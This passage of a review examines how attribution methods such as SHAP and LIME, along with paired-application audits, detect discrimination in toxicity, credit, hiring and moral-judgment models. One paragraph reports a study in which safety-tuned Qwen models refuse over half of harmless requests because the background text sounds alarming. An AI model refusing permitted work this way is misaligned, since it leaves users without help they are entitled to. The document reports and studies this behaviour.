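Attributions may also help when no fair word swap exists, because they don't need a replacement word. For example, changing "Black Lives Matter" to "White Lives Matter" changes a comment's political meaning, so a different toxicity score would not be evidence of bias. But the study cannot show how well attributions work in such cases, because it tests them against individual unfairness, which is unreliable when the swap is unfair.

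Both approaches depend on the auditor's list of identity words. Wang and colleagues tested an incomplete list by computing reliance from only five pronouns, while still measuring unfairness with all 222 words for each gender. The correlations barely changed, which suggests that an auditor can miss a few words without much harm. But pronouns are common in comments about men and women, so other short lists may work less well, and the test did not cover kinds of signals that are missing from the list altogether.

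Dialect is one such signal. Ghimire (2025) found in *How AI Fails* that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, scored texts in African-American English as 1.8 times as toxic on average as texts in Standard American English. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that dialect also shifted the results of safety filters for image generators, while a matched amount of random typos had a negligible effect. A comment in dialect may contain no identity word, which leaves sensitive token reliance undefined. An attribution would at best spread its scores over many ordinary words, none of which names a race. An auditor can still run a behavioural test by rewriting the whole comment in another dialect.

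## Can attributions trace discrimination that runs through proxies?

In text, an auditor can at least start with a list of identity words. In a table of applicants, a proxy such as marital status or home address usually has its own column, so every attribution method gives it a score. It is hard to decide how much of that score to count as the influence of sex or race, and two versions of SHAP divide it differently.

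### Two answers from SHAP

Suppose a hiring model receives two columns, sex (1 for men, 0 for women) and membership of a men's sports club. Half of past applicants are men, and all of the men but none of the women are members. The model outputs the club column and ignores sex, so men score 1, women score 0 and the average is 0.5. A man's input is (1, 1), and his score is 0.5 above the average. SHAP must divide that 0.5 between the two columns.

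The division depends on what replaces an absent column. Interventional SHAP draws the replacement from all past applicants, regardless of the man's other values. Conditional SHAP (also called observational) draws it only from applicants who share the values already known, so if the man's sex is known, the replacement for his club column comes from other men.

| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
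| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, club known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, sex known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| **SHAP score for club** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **SHAP score for sex** | **0** | **0.25** |

Interventional SHAP shows which columns the model's formula uses, so it is relevant to the simplest form of direct discrimination, where the model uses the protected characteristic itself. Conditional SHAP reflects how much knowing someone's sex changes the model's expected output, which is closer to the disadvantage that a claim of indirect discrimination starts from.

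Neither interventional nor conditional SHAP matches the legal categories exactly. Membership in a club that includes all the men and no women might count as inextricably linked to sex, which would make basing decisions on it direct discrimination in EU law. Yet if the model uses only the club column, interventional SHAP gives sex a score of zero. Conditional SHAP gives each column 0.25 whether the model uses only club membership or only sex, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which column the model uses. Interventional SHAP does distinguish the two cases, but only by running the model on combinations that match no real person, such as women who belong to the club.

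Researchers have argued for years about whether the conditional or interventional version of SHAP is correct. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the interventional version and point out that the SHAP software used it to approximate the conditional version, on which SHAP's theory was based. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious flaws in both, because conditional SHAP requires an additional model of how the features are related and interventional SHAP relies on unrealistic inputs.

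Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, then set each applicant's top-ranked features to the average, one by one. Predicted risk fell much further when they ranked the features by interventional SHAP, because conditional SHAP can credit features the model doesn't use. In a mortality model that excluded body mass index, conditional SHAP still gave that feature a score. They suggest using this property to detect reliance on a sensitive feature that a developer has left out, although they note that checking correlations is another way to find proxies.

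Conditional SHAP can also miss a proxy. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the only feature the model uses is equally likely to be 1, −1, 2 or −2, and the protected characteristic is the square of that feature. One group gets outputs of 1 and −1, and the other gets 2 and −2. Both groups' outputs average zero, and both versions of SHAP give the protected characteristic a score of zero for everyone. But with a cut-off of 1.5, the model would accept half of the second group and nobody from the first. Conditional SHAP would detect this difference if the auditor explained the accept-or-reject decision instead of the raw output, but comparing selection rates would also detect it.

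### Three census datasets

In *Explanations as Bias Detectors*, Papanikou, Pla Karidi and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed test on real tabular data. They trained random forests (models that combine many decision trees) to predict whether a person's income is high, using the Adult data from 1994 and newer census data from 2023 for California and Louisiana. For samples of 50 or 100 people per group, they then computed LIME and SHAP scores and used DiCE, which searches for a small set of changes to a person's features that would reverse the prediction.

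These are their results for sex. The LIME and SHAP rows give the average score of the sex column for men minus that for women, among people the model predicted to have a high income. The DiCE row covers people with the opposite prediction and gives how much more often the search changed the sex column for women than for men.

| | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in selection rates | 0.165 | 0.108 | 0.256 |
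| Gap in LIME scores | 0.132 | 0.116 | 0.216 |
| Gap in SHAP scores | 0.014 | 0.076 | 0.194 |
| Gap in DiCE changes (percentage points) | 43 | 10 | 16 |
| Gap in selection rates after dropping sex | 0.152 | 0.064 | 0.129 |

All three methods indicate that the models favour men, which agrees with the selection rates. But they give different rankings of how much the sex column matters in each model. LIME and SHAP both put Louisiana first but rank Adult and California in opposite orders, while DiCE puts Adult first. The numbers need not match, because a coefficient in LIME's linear model and a Shapley value are different quantities. The order matters more, since an auditor with limited time would use it to decide which model to investigate.

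The last row gives a rough check on SHAP. Dropping the sex column and retraining reduced the selection gap by 0.013 on Adult, 0.044 in California and 0.127 in Louisiana, the same order SHAP gave. This supports SHAP only weakly, because a retrained model can switch to proxies, as in the ROAR tests. Swapping the sex column in the original models would have measured their reliance on it directly.

For race, LIME and SHAP can differ even in direction. On the Adult dataset, the gap between white and Black people's scores for race was 0.002 with LIME and −0.092 with SHAP. If the sign means the same as it does for sex, the SHAP scores imply that race helped the Black people the model selected, even though the model's selection rate was 9.9 percentage points higher for white people.

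Papanikou and colleagues still conclude that auditors can trust the explanations to some extent, because replacing the top-ranked features with their averages changed the predictions more than replacing random ones did. But a method could pass this test, like other removal tests, and still misjudge the one feature the auditor is investigating.

Practitioners notice such conflicts too. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), they compared pairs of explanations for the same prediction, including LIME and KernelSHAP explanations of predictions about defendants. In 50% of responses, they said the explanations mostly disagreed, and in another 18%, they said the explanations completely disagreed.

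### What happens when sex is dropped

After Papanikou and colleagues removed the sex column, 92% of the selection gap remained in the Adult dataset, compared with 59% in the newer California dataset and 50% in the newer Louisiana one. One likely reason is that only Adult has a relationship column, which acts as a proxy for sex because one of its categories is "Husband".

As this explanation predicts, SHAP scores for marital status and relationship rose in the Adult model without sex, and LIME showed the same shift. An auditor who saw only this model could therefore learn which columns now carry the difference between men and women.

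But the rise doesn't prove that the model uses marital status as a substitute for sex. Married people may differ in income for other reasons, and the new model may rely more on marital status only because it has fewer columns available. Separating these explanations requires a test within each sex, such as whether marital status predicts income equally well among women and among men.

How an auditor averages the scores can also hide the problem. On Adult, the average absolute LIME score for sex was almost the same for men and women, which looks like equal treatment. The signed averages showed that sex raised men's predictions and lowered women's. If every man scores +0.07 and every woman −0.07, both absolute averages are 0.07, although the gap between the groups is 0.14. Signed averages can hide effects too, because a feature that helps half of the women and harms the other half equally will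 average zero for women.

### Dividing up a group gap

Since SHAP scores satisfy completeness, the differences between two groups' average scores add up to the difference between their average outputs:

$$\bar{f}_{\text{women}} - \bar{f}_{\text{men}} = \sum_i \left( \bar{a}_{i,\text{women}} - \bar{a}_{i,\text{men}} \right)$$

Here $\bar{f}$ is a group's average output and $\bar{a}_i$ its average score for feature $i$. In the sports club example, interventional SHAP assigns the whole gap to the club, and conditional SHAP assigns half to each column.

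*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, shows how to decompose a gap in predicted risk between men and women into contributions from each input feature. It uses simulated loan applicants, with men and women equally likely to default. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes, the model predicts a higher risk for women, and the decomposition assigns the gap to reported income.

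A harder scenario contains two errors that offset each other. The records miss some of the women's defaults, which makes women look safer, and understate their job histories, which makes them look riskier. The average predictions for women and men show no measurable difference, so comparing them would miss both errors, but the decomposition shows two large gaps in opposite directions, one for job history and one for a score for purchases from "brand X". That score has nothing to do with default but is correlated with sex, so the model uses it to reproduce the error in the default records.

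The tutorial then retrains the model with sex as an extra column. The gap previously attributed to brand X is now attributed entirely to sex, while the gap attributed to job history does not change. Retraining this way is useful for distinguishing a proxy from a feature with a problem of its own, but the auditor needs the training data and permission to use sex in a test model. The simulation is also a favourable case, because its model adds up separate functions of each feature and so excludes the interactions between features that cause many of SHAP's problems.

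Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add significance tests and keep each group's contributions separate, which matters when choosing a remedy. If income raises acceptance rates for both sexes but helps men more, reducing its role narrows the gap by making both groups worse off. If marital status helps men and harms women, reducing its role lowers men's acceptance rate and raises women's. On census income data, they found that age, working hours and marital status contributed to the gap between men and women.

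Mougan and colleagues compare groups' whole distributions of attributions instead of their averages. They train a second model, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict each person's protected characteristic from the SHAP scores of the other features. The audited model passes if the inspector does no better than chance. By completeness, groups with the same distribution of attributions must also have the same distribution of outputs, but the reverse does not hold, as the offsetting errors in the loan simulation show.

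The name "equal treatment" overstates what the Inspector tests, however. Suppose a lender adds a point for each year in a job and a point for each year at an address. If women tend to stay longer in their jobs and men at their addresses, the Inspector can tell the groups apart, even though the lender applies the same formula to everyone and the groups' total scores may be equal. The Inspector detects that the model uses features whose values differ between the groups. In Weerts and colleagues' terms, it detects proxy capacity and proxy use together. That makes it a reasonable screening tool, but it doesn't establish whether the model discriminates.

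### Running SHAP twice

An auditor who repeats the analysis may get different top features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same model and person, each time with a new sample of 100 people to supply the replacement values. For a neural network built for tables, the top three features in two runs differed by more than a randomised baseline in 24% of comparisons on census income data, 28% on German credit data and 49% on Give Me Some Credit, a larger set of credit records. On Give Me Some Credit, even the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons.

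The usual measure of distance between two sets of scores showed almost none of this, because small changes in scores can reorder features of similar importance. Some explanations were unstable even when the predictions were confident. Summarising the replacement data by clusters made the runs agree more, but on the Give Me Some Credit dataset the top three features then usually differed from those obtained with the full training data. Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread over several runs. An auditor could also use the full training data for a single disputed decision, but this would be too slow for thousands of applicants.

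Small changes to an applicant's data can have a similar effect. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) warn that realistic changes to an input can shift SHAP scores a great deal. They propose measuring stability separately for each demographic group.

Retraining a model can also reverse the order in which SHAP ranks correlated features. In a proxy audit, as Caraker and colleagues point out, the random seed could therefore determine whether a postcode that reveals race outranks income, and conditional SHAP does not help if the two features have equal effects. A reversal also requires the features to be about equally important. In a set of 32,581 LendingClub loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and the order never changed. The proposed remedy is to average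 SHAP scores over at least 25 models and report ties. That suits a lender choosing a modelling approach, but the average might not describe the model used to reject a particular borrower.

### Was the proxy justified?

Even a stable and faithful decomposition does not show whether the model should use the proxy. In the loan simulation, SHAP would assign reported income the same share of the gap whether women's incomes were misreported or really lower, and the tutorial acknowledges that SHAP cannot distinguish the two. The remedies differ because an employer or lender can correct a recording error but has to justify relying on a real difference.

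Graduate admissions at Berkeley are the standard example of this problem. In 1973 the university admitted about 34.6% of the women who applied and 44.3% of the men, though individual departments admitted both at about the same rate. A faithful attribution for a model of those decisions would give the credit to department and little or none to sex. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) objects that explaining the gap by department may not rule out discrimination, because social norms and a lack of role models influence which department people choose.

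*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) calls a feature "resolving" if one accepts it as a legitimate route from the protected characteristic to the decision. Discrimination is unresolved if some route passes through no resolving feature. The thesis shows that criteria based only on observed data cannot determine whether a predictor discriminates in this way. An auditor with access to the model can at least find out which columns it uses, but the model doesn't show how sex or race affects those columns or which routes to accept.

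In some versions of SHAP, the auditor's view of the proxy determines the result. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) restricts the order in which features enter the calculation. If the sports club always enters before sex, conditional SHAP gives the club 0.5 and sex 0, and if sex enters first, the scores are reversed. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) show in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* that these scores can be counter-intuitive unless the model is additive.

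*Rational Shapley Values* (2021) examined COMPAS, a criminal justice tool that predicts reoffending, and found that race received more credit when the method counted effects that pass through other features. That result depends on an assumed causal order in which race can influence those features.

Removing a disputed column from a model provides evidence about whether its use is justified, because it shows how much accuracy the model loses and how far the gap between groups narrows. In California, removing sex lowered the income model's accuracy by about three percentage points and cut the selection gap by 41%. Repeating the experiment with marital status would measure the same trade-off for a proxy, but a court would still have to decide whether the extra accuracy justified the larger gap.

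## What do attributions reveal about moral judgments?

In a lender's table, each feature has its own column, so an attribution can score every candidate reason. But the reasons for a moral judgment are often relations that no single word expresses. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) lists factors that affect people's verdicts on dilemmas, including what the agent intended and knew, whether the harm was inevitable, and whether the agent acted or failed to act. An attribution scores each word separately. "The guard hit the prisoner" and "The prisoner hit the guard" contain the same words, and an auditor who learns that "hit" has the highest score still doesn't know whether the model would judge the two differently.

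Even correct scores can hide how a model combines harm and intent. Suppose one model assigns a full point of blame to acts that are both harmful and deliberate, and none to any other act. A second model adds half a point for harm and half a point for intent. With a harmless accident as the baseline, the SHAP scores for a deliberate harm are 0.5 for harm and 0.5 for intent in both models. But only the second model assigns any blame for a harmful accident.

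Language models may also track roles less reliably than they track words. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that models were less sensitive to swapping the roles of two participants in a sentence than to replacing one participant with another, and that the smallest version of GPT-2 was not sensitive to the swap at all. These were older models tested on ordinary sentences. Still, an auditor who sees "guard", "hit" and "prisoner" highlighted will automatically infer who hit whom, even though the model may not have used that information.

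### Three men against three criminals

Goel and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by using structured input instead of text. They trained a transformer with 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of people's choices in dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dilemma has two groups, and the model receives 23 tokens for each group, one per character type. Each token records the type, the number present and the group. The model matches people's choices 77% of the time on dilemmas held back from training.

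To measure how each type affects the choice, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas. They estimated how much a type's presence in a group changed the model's probability of favouring that group, after adjusting for the sizes of both groups.

| Character in the group | Change in the probability of favouring it |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
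| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man or woman | −0.01 to −0.02 |
| Homeless person | −0.04 |
| Cat | −0.05 |
| Old woman | −0.06 |
| Criminal | −0.10 |

These figures amount to a behavioural audit. The 0.15 difference between a girl and an old woman suggests that age affects whom the model favours, which an auditor could already investigate.

For single decisions, Goel and colleagues use gradient-weighted attention relevance, which they illustrate with one dilemma, three men against three criminals. "Criminal" scored 0.27. The tokens for the crossing signal and for intervention scored 0.04 each, and female and male doctors scored 0.03 each, although the dilemma contains no doctors. "Man" scored 0.01 for both the group with three men and the group with none.

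The top score, 0.27, fits the large average effect of criminals, but it doesn't show whether being criminals counted for or against them. The paper describes the score as a share of the positive evidence for the second group, which is the criminals, yet on average criminals count against their group. This mismatch may have arisen because the researchers ran the method twice, once with the groups in each order, and averaged the scores. If both runs explained the preference for whichever group came second, the average mixes evidence for favouring the criminals with evidence for favouring the men. The method also discards negative products, so a character that counted heavily against the explained choice could end up with almost no relevance.

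Absent characters receive relevance because the model has a token for every character type in both groups, even when the number is zero. Attention gives every token some weight, and the method converts that weight into relevance wherever the gradient is positive. The 46 scores sum to 1, so equal shares would be about 0.02 each, barely less than the doctors' 0.03. The six people in the dilemma account for only 0.28, and the other 0.72 goes to absent characters and to circumstances such as the crossing signal. Absence can be a reason for a choice, since a model might abandon a group partly because it contains no doctor. Testing this would require adding a doctor and seeing whether the choice changed.

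The score for "Man" is just as hard to interpret. It might mean that the model treats men as neutral, which is consistent with their average effect. But deleting the three men would leave three criminals on one side and nobody on the other, and if the model's output depends at all on the number of people, it would probably change.

One illustrated dilemma cannot validate the method, particularly when the highest score falls on the character most readers would expect. A proper test would replace each character in thousands of dilemmas, record how the choice changed, and compare those changes with the relevance scores. Goel and colleagues report no such comparison, although it would take little computing power with such a small model.

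The comparison matters because information can be easy to read from a network and still contribute little to its decisions, as another of their experiments shows. They looked for neurons that carry the network's ranking of characters and found 45 (out of 256 in one layer) from which they could predict which group the ranking favoured with about 95% accuracy. Disabling those neurons lowered the model's agreement with the ranking only from 92.1% to 90.8%.

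The same caution applies to larger models. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) lists the neurons that were most active on 54 moral prompts. About 5% of the listed neurons had ethics-related descriptions. The highest-ranked of these was typically third in trolley problems, where the model must choose between one life and five, and ninth in other prompts. Dasdan and colleagues warn that a high rank does not by itself show how much a neuron affects the model's output.

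### Moral language, guilt and refusals

Most applications of attribution to text explain classifiers that detect moral language. In *What does a Text Classifier Learn about Morality?*, Liscio, Araque and colleagues (2023) trained BERT to label tweets from seven subject areas with ten moral categories, such as fairness and betrayal. For each area, they added up each word's SHAP scores across all the tweets to list the words that most influenced each label. "Treason" had a standardised score of 24.6 for betrayal in tweets about Black Lives Matter, but only 2.6 in tweets about All Lives Matter. For subversion, the All Lives Matter list included "overthrow" and "mayhem", while the Black Lives Matter list included "encourage" and "defiance".

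Liscio and colleagues asked 159 people which subject areas had similar lists, and compared their answers with a distance computed from the scores. The average correlation was 0.4, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity. But the participants saw only the lists, so their answers can't show whether the words had influenced the classifiers. Classifiers also usually transferred better between areas with similar lists (a correlation of −0.79 between distance and accuracy), which suggests that the lists reflect something real. However, areas with similar tweets could have both similar lists and better transfer even if individual scores were wrong.

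A list of words for a whole category can also mislead about how a word relates to verdicts. *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2022) explained a BERT classifier of posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The explanation listed "edit" as a sign of a favourable verdict, although posts containing it were more likely than average to fall in the unfavourable class. This can happen if "edit" tends to occur alongside other words that count against the writer, but an auditor who read only the explanation would expect the opposite pattern.

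Judgments of guilt are closer to the uses of AI that worry auditors. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (Kreiss, Wang and Potts, 2020) collected readers' ratings of how likely suspects were to be guilty in 1,821 crime reports. The readers also highlighted the words behind their ratings, often hedges such as "allegedly". A BERT model learned to predict the ratings, but the words that Integrated Gradients picked out did not correspond closely to the highlights. Since the highlights record only the readers' reasons, the mismatch doesn't show that the attributions were unfaithful to the model.

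Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, applied input times gradient to a chatbot's safety decisions. They divided each request into background sentences and the question, because a chatbot may refuse a harmless question only because the background sounds alarming. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on different kinds of examples. The question received clearly more positive attribution than the background only in the version trained to reason about consequences, and the paper presents this as a key reason the training worked.

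The models' behaviour supports that account only weakly. When the background and the question pointed in opposite directions, the version trained on consequences refused 53.2% of the harmless requests and answered 16.7% of the harmful ones. A version trained on more general safety reasoning had a different attribution pattern but nearly the same results, 55.0% and 19.5%. The scores also explain only the first six tokens of each response, not the eventual refusal. A model trained to begin by discussing consequences might restate the question first, which would raise the question's score whether or not the model then refused. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is limited to surface-level correlations.

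### Changing a few words of the dilemma

There is very little direct evidence on whether attributions of moral verdicts are faithful. None of these studies compares word scores with how the verdict changes when someone edits the case. Other researchers have edited cases without computing attributions, and their results show what a faithful attribution would have to reproduce.

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the wording of 30 moral scenarios that greatly changed their meaning. People and language models rated the acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical).

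| Change of wording | People's rating | GPT-4o-mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to release "wrongfully" → "rightfully" convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

Across all the scenarios, the average rating moved by 2.20 points for people, 1.18 for Llama-3.1 70B and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini. Newer models may well respond to more of these changes.

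The beard scenario is a useful test of attribution methods because replacing "shame" barely affected GPT-4o-mini's rating, even though most readers would expect it to be the most important word. An explanation that highlighted "shame" would look right, but it would lead an auditor to wrongly conclude that the model had condemned the humiliation.

Other edits affect verdicts without changing any one important word. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), the largest study of this kind, made several kinds of changes to 2,939 personal dilemmas from Reddit and collected 129,156 verdicts from four models. Trivial changes, such as a different location, altered 7.5% of verdicts, no more than changed when the models were simply run again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%. Changing "I" to "the main person" affects wording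 throughout the story, so an attribution would probably spread the effect over dozens of pronouns and verbs, as it would with dialect.

Asking for the explanation before the verdict, instead of after it, changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited dilemmas. An auditor who scores only the words of the dilemma, and not the instructions, would miss this influence.

Two judges can also reach the same verdict but ascribe different motives to the person they judge. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) uses "attribution" in its psychological sense of ascribing motives to a person, and computes no scores for input words. People and five language models judged a doctor who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. Both generally judged the doctor's character more favorably when the doctor reported it. The study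 also asked about motives. On a six-point scale, reporting left people's ratings of the doctor's wish to help others unchanged (−0.01), while the models' ratings rose by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. A faithful word-level attribution for the character verdict might correctly mark "reported" as decisive and still not reveal this difference, because it explains only that verdict.

### When the model reasons before it answers

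Many current models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict, so the verdict depends on both the case and the generated text. If the last sentence of reasoning is "So he did nothing wrong", an ordinary attribution of the verdict will give most of the credit to that sentence and little to the facts of the case. That may be faithful to the final step, but it doesn't show which facts mattered.

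Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by chaining scores through the generated text. They use an existing method to score how much each earlier sentence contributed to each generated one. They set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\max(0, s_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0, s_{ik})}, \qquad Y = W + W^2 + W^3 + \cdots = W(I - W)^{-1}$$

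Here $s_{ij}$ is the score of sentence $j$ for generated sentence $i$, and $W$ is the table of rescaled scores. $W$ contains the direct contributions, $W^2$ contains those that pass through one intermediate sentence, and so on. $Y$ is the sum of all these direct and indirect contributions.

Suppose Ben lied to the police to protect his sister. The model writes one sentence of reasoning about the case, which depends on the lie with weight 0.2 and on his motive with weight 0.8. Its verdict, "acceptable", depends on the reasoning with weight 0.9 and directly on the lie with weight 0.1.

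| Fact | Direct | Through the reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben lied | 0.10 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.28 |
| He was protecting his sister | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.72 |

Direct scores alone would suggest that the sister was irrelevant.

Walker and Ewetz tested the method on four small Llama and Qwen models, using tasks that involved listing facts, solving maths problems and answering questions in several steps. In deletion tests, chaining improved on direct scores in all 80 main comparisons, by an average of 11% on the factual tasks and 16% on maths. They also mixed irrelevant sentences into the maths problems and checked whether each necessary sentence received a roughly equal share of the attribution. Chaining did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, but even the best combination gave an appropriate share to only 63.5% of the necessary sentences on average.

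None of the tasks involved moral verdicts, where discarding negative scores would be a serious loss. Ben's lie probably counts against the verdict "acceptable", but the graph can show it only as support or as irrelevant. The graph would misrepresent mitigating facts in the same way when the verdict is "guilty". Walker and Ewetz accept that negative scores can be informative, but argue that passing them along the chain makes the results unstable.

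Chaining also holds the model's original reasoning fixed. An auditor can capture the whole effect of changing "his sister" to "his boss" by running the model again so that it writes new reasoning. Each version needs several runs, because the models in the Reddit study gave inconsistent judgments on 4% to 13% of dilemmas even when nothing had changed.

Reading a model's stated reasons is easier than either approach, but those reasons can omit what changed the verdict. In one of the Reddit dilemmas, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. In the quoted reasons, models call him "paternalistic" and "judgmental" for trying to influence her, which he had done in both versions. Longer reasoning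 doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. When reasoning models visibly rechecked their conclusions under all three ways of asking, their verdicts agreed 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked, probably because ambiguous cases prompt more checking.

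## How do behavioural audits test hiring systems, and what do they miss?

Researchers can learn what changes a model's moral verdicts by editing the dilemma, without explaining the model's internals. Hiring audits either use paired applications or compare selection rates between groups. Paired applications are a form of counterfactual swap that is older than language models.

### Paired applications

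The paired design comes from studies of employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and assigned the names at random. CVs with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than CVs with distinctively Black names. Researchers call this a correspondence audit. An employer who received one CV under two names would notice, so these studies vary the CVs and compare averages. A model that handles each request separately won't notice, which lets the auditor use exact copies:

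1. Collect CVs for a job, including some from unqualified people. Otherwise the audit cannot detect a system that promotes unqualified members of a favoured group.
2. Copy each CV and change only the signals of the characteristic, such as the first name.
3. Submit the copies separately, and repeatedly if the model's answers vary.
4. Compare the two outcomes within each pair.

Suppose an auditor does this with 500 CVs at a company that interviews everyone who scores 0.50 or above. (The figures are hypothetical.)

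| | Man's version interviewed | Man's version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's version interviewed | 140 | 8 |
| Woman's version rejected | 22 | 330 |

The company interviews 32.4% of the men's versions and 29.6% of the women's. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor needs only the 30 pairs with different outcomes, of which 22 favour the man's version and 8 the woman's. If sex made no difference on balance, each of those pairs would be equally likely to favour either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.6% of the time. With 500 men and 500 unrelated women, the same interview rates would be only weak evidence of bias, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

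### Comparing selection rates

The second design needs no altered CVs. For each group $g$, the auditor computes an impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio}_g = \frac{\text{selection rate of } g}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}$$

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978, an impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group) below 0.80 is a warning sign of disparate impact. Suppose a company interviews 120 of 400 men (30%) and 46 of 200 women (23%). The impact ratio for women is 0.23/0.30 = 0.77, so the company fails. If it had interviewed two more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80 and the company would have passed.

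Sampling error matters more than those two interviews. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 1.03, so the figures are compatible with both a severe disparity and none. With large samples, a company can pass despite a gap that chance would almost never produce. For example, a company that interviews 30% of 4,000 men and 25% of 2,000 women passes with a ratio of 0.83. The company in the paired example also passes, at 0.91, despite rejecting 22 women's CVs that it would have accepted from men.

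A selection rate reflects every difference between the groups, including proxies nobody has listed and real differences in qualifications. A paired test measures only the effect of the signals the auditor changed, because it holds everything else fixed.

### Language models as recruiters

The running example of a hiring model that penalises "women's" has a real precedent. In 2018 Reuters reported that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to mark down CVs containing that word. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ran an early large audit of language models in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*. They added names to more than 500 CVs and used three models to rank the CVs by similarity to job descriptions. White-associated names came out significantly ahead in 85.1% of tests, and female-associated names in only 11.1%.

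Other audits have produced conflicting results. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, list studies in which models favoured women and minorities, and others in which models penalised minority applicants. These studies used different models, CVs and names, so comparing them cannot show what caused the disagreement. One proposed explanation is that models favour minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalise some of them when ranking applicants side by side.

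Vohra and Ravikiran tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, with 40,726 requests. Applications for jobs, loans and medical triage were identical except for the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted 56% of applications overall, and the rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points (95% interval −0.5 to +0.2).

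A null result is informative only to the extent that the test can detect bias, so the researchers also planted disparities in the triage rankings. The analysis recovered a planted gap of 0.50 rank positions as 0.48, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero. With another 12,000 ranking slots, the researchers ruled out a hiring penalty for Black names as large as the biggest ranking penalty in the study that had suggested the reversal. The question remained open for lending and triage.

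### The form of the question

The order of the applications mattered about as much as any demographic trait. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 positions, an effect at least comparable to the largest one for race. The four open-weight models in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) showed the opposite preference. They were more likely to choose the stronger of two CVs when it came second, and with two of the models, the stronger CV lost more often than not when it came first. An auditor who always listed the man first could therefore mistake a preference for a position in the list for a bias for or against women.

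Roy and colleagues also compared ways of asking for a verdict. They wrote a CV for each of 14 jobs in India, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones, which gave 210 CVs in all. This table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, for which the verdict worsened after they removed three required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 | 13 |
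| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 | 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 | 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 | 14 |

Nemotron's shortlisting decisions hardly responded to missing qualifications, so an auditor would learn little from finding that they didn't respond to names either. Scores are a better test of whether a signal affects the model at all, but an applicant is harmed only if the decision also changes.

The paper tested 400 first names associated with five racial and ethnic groups while keeping the qualifications the same. Nemotron's scores showed 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three models' scores showed none. For example, Nemotron's median score for the same orthopaedic surgeon's CV was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The paper's summary that there was "little or no bias" in any of the models understates the differences in Nemotron's scores.

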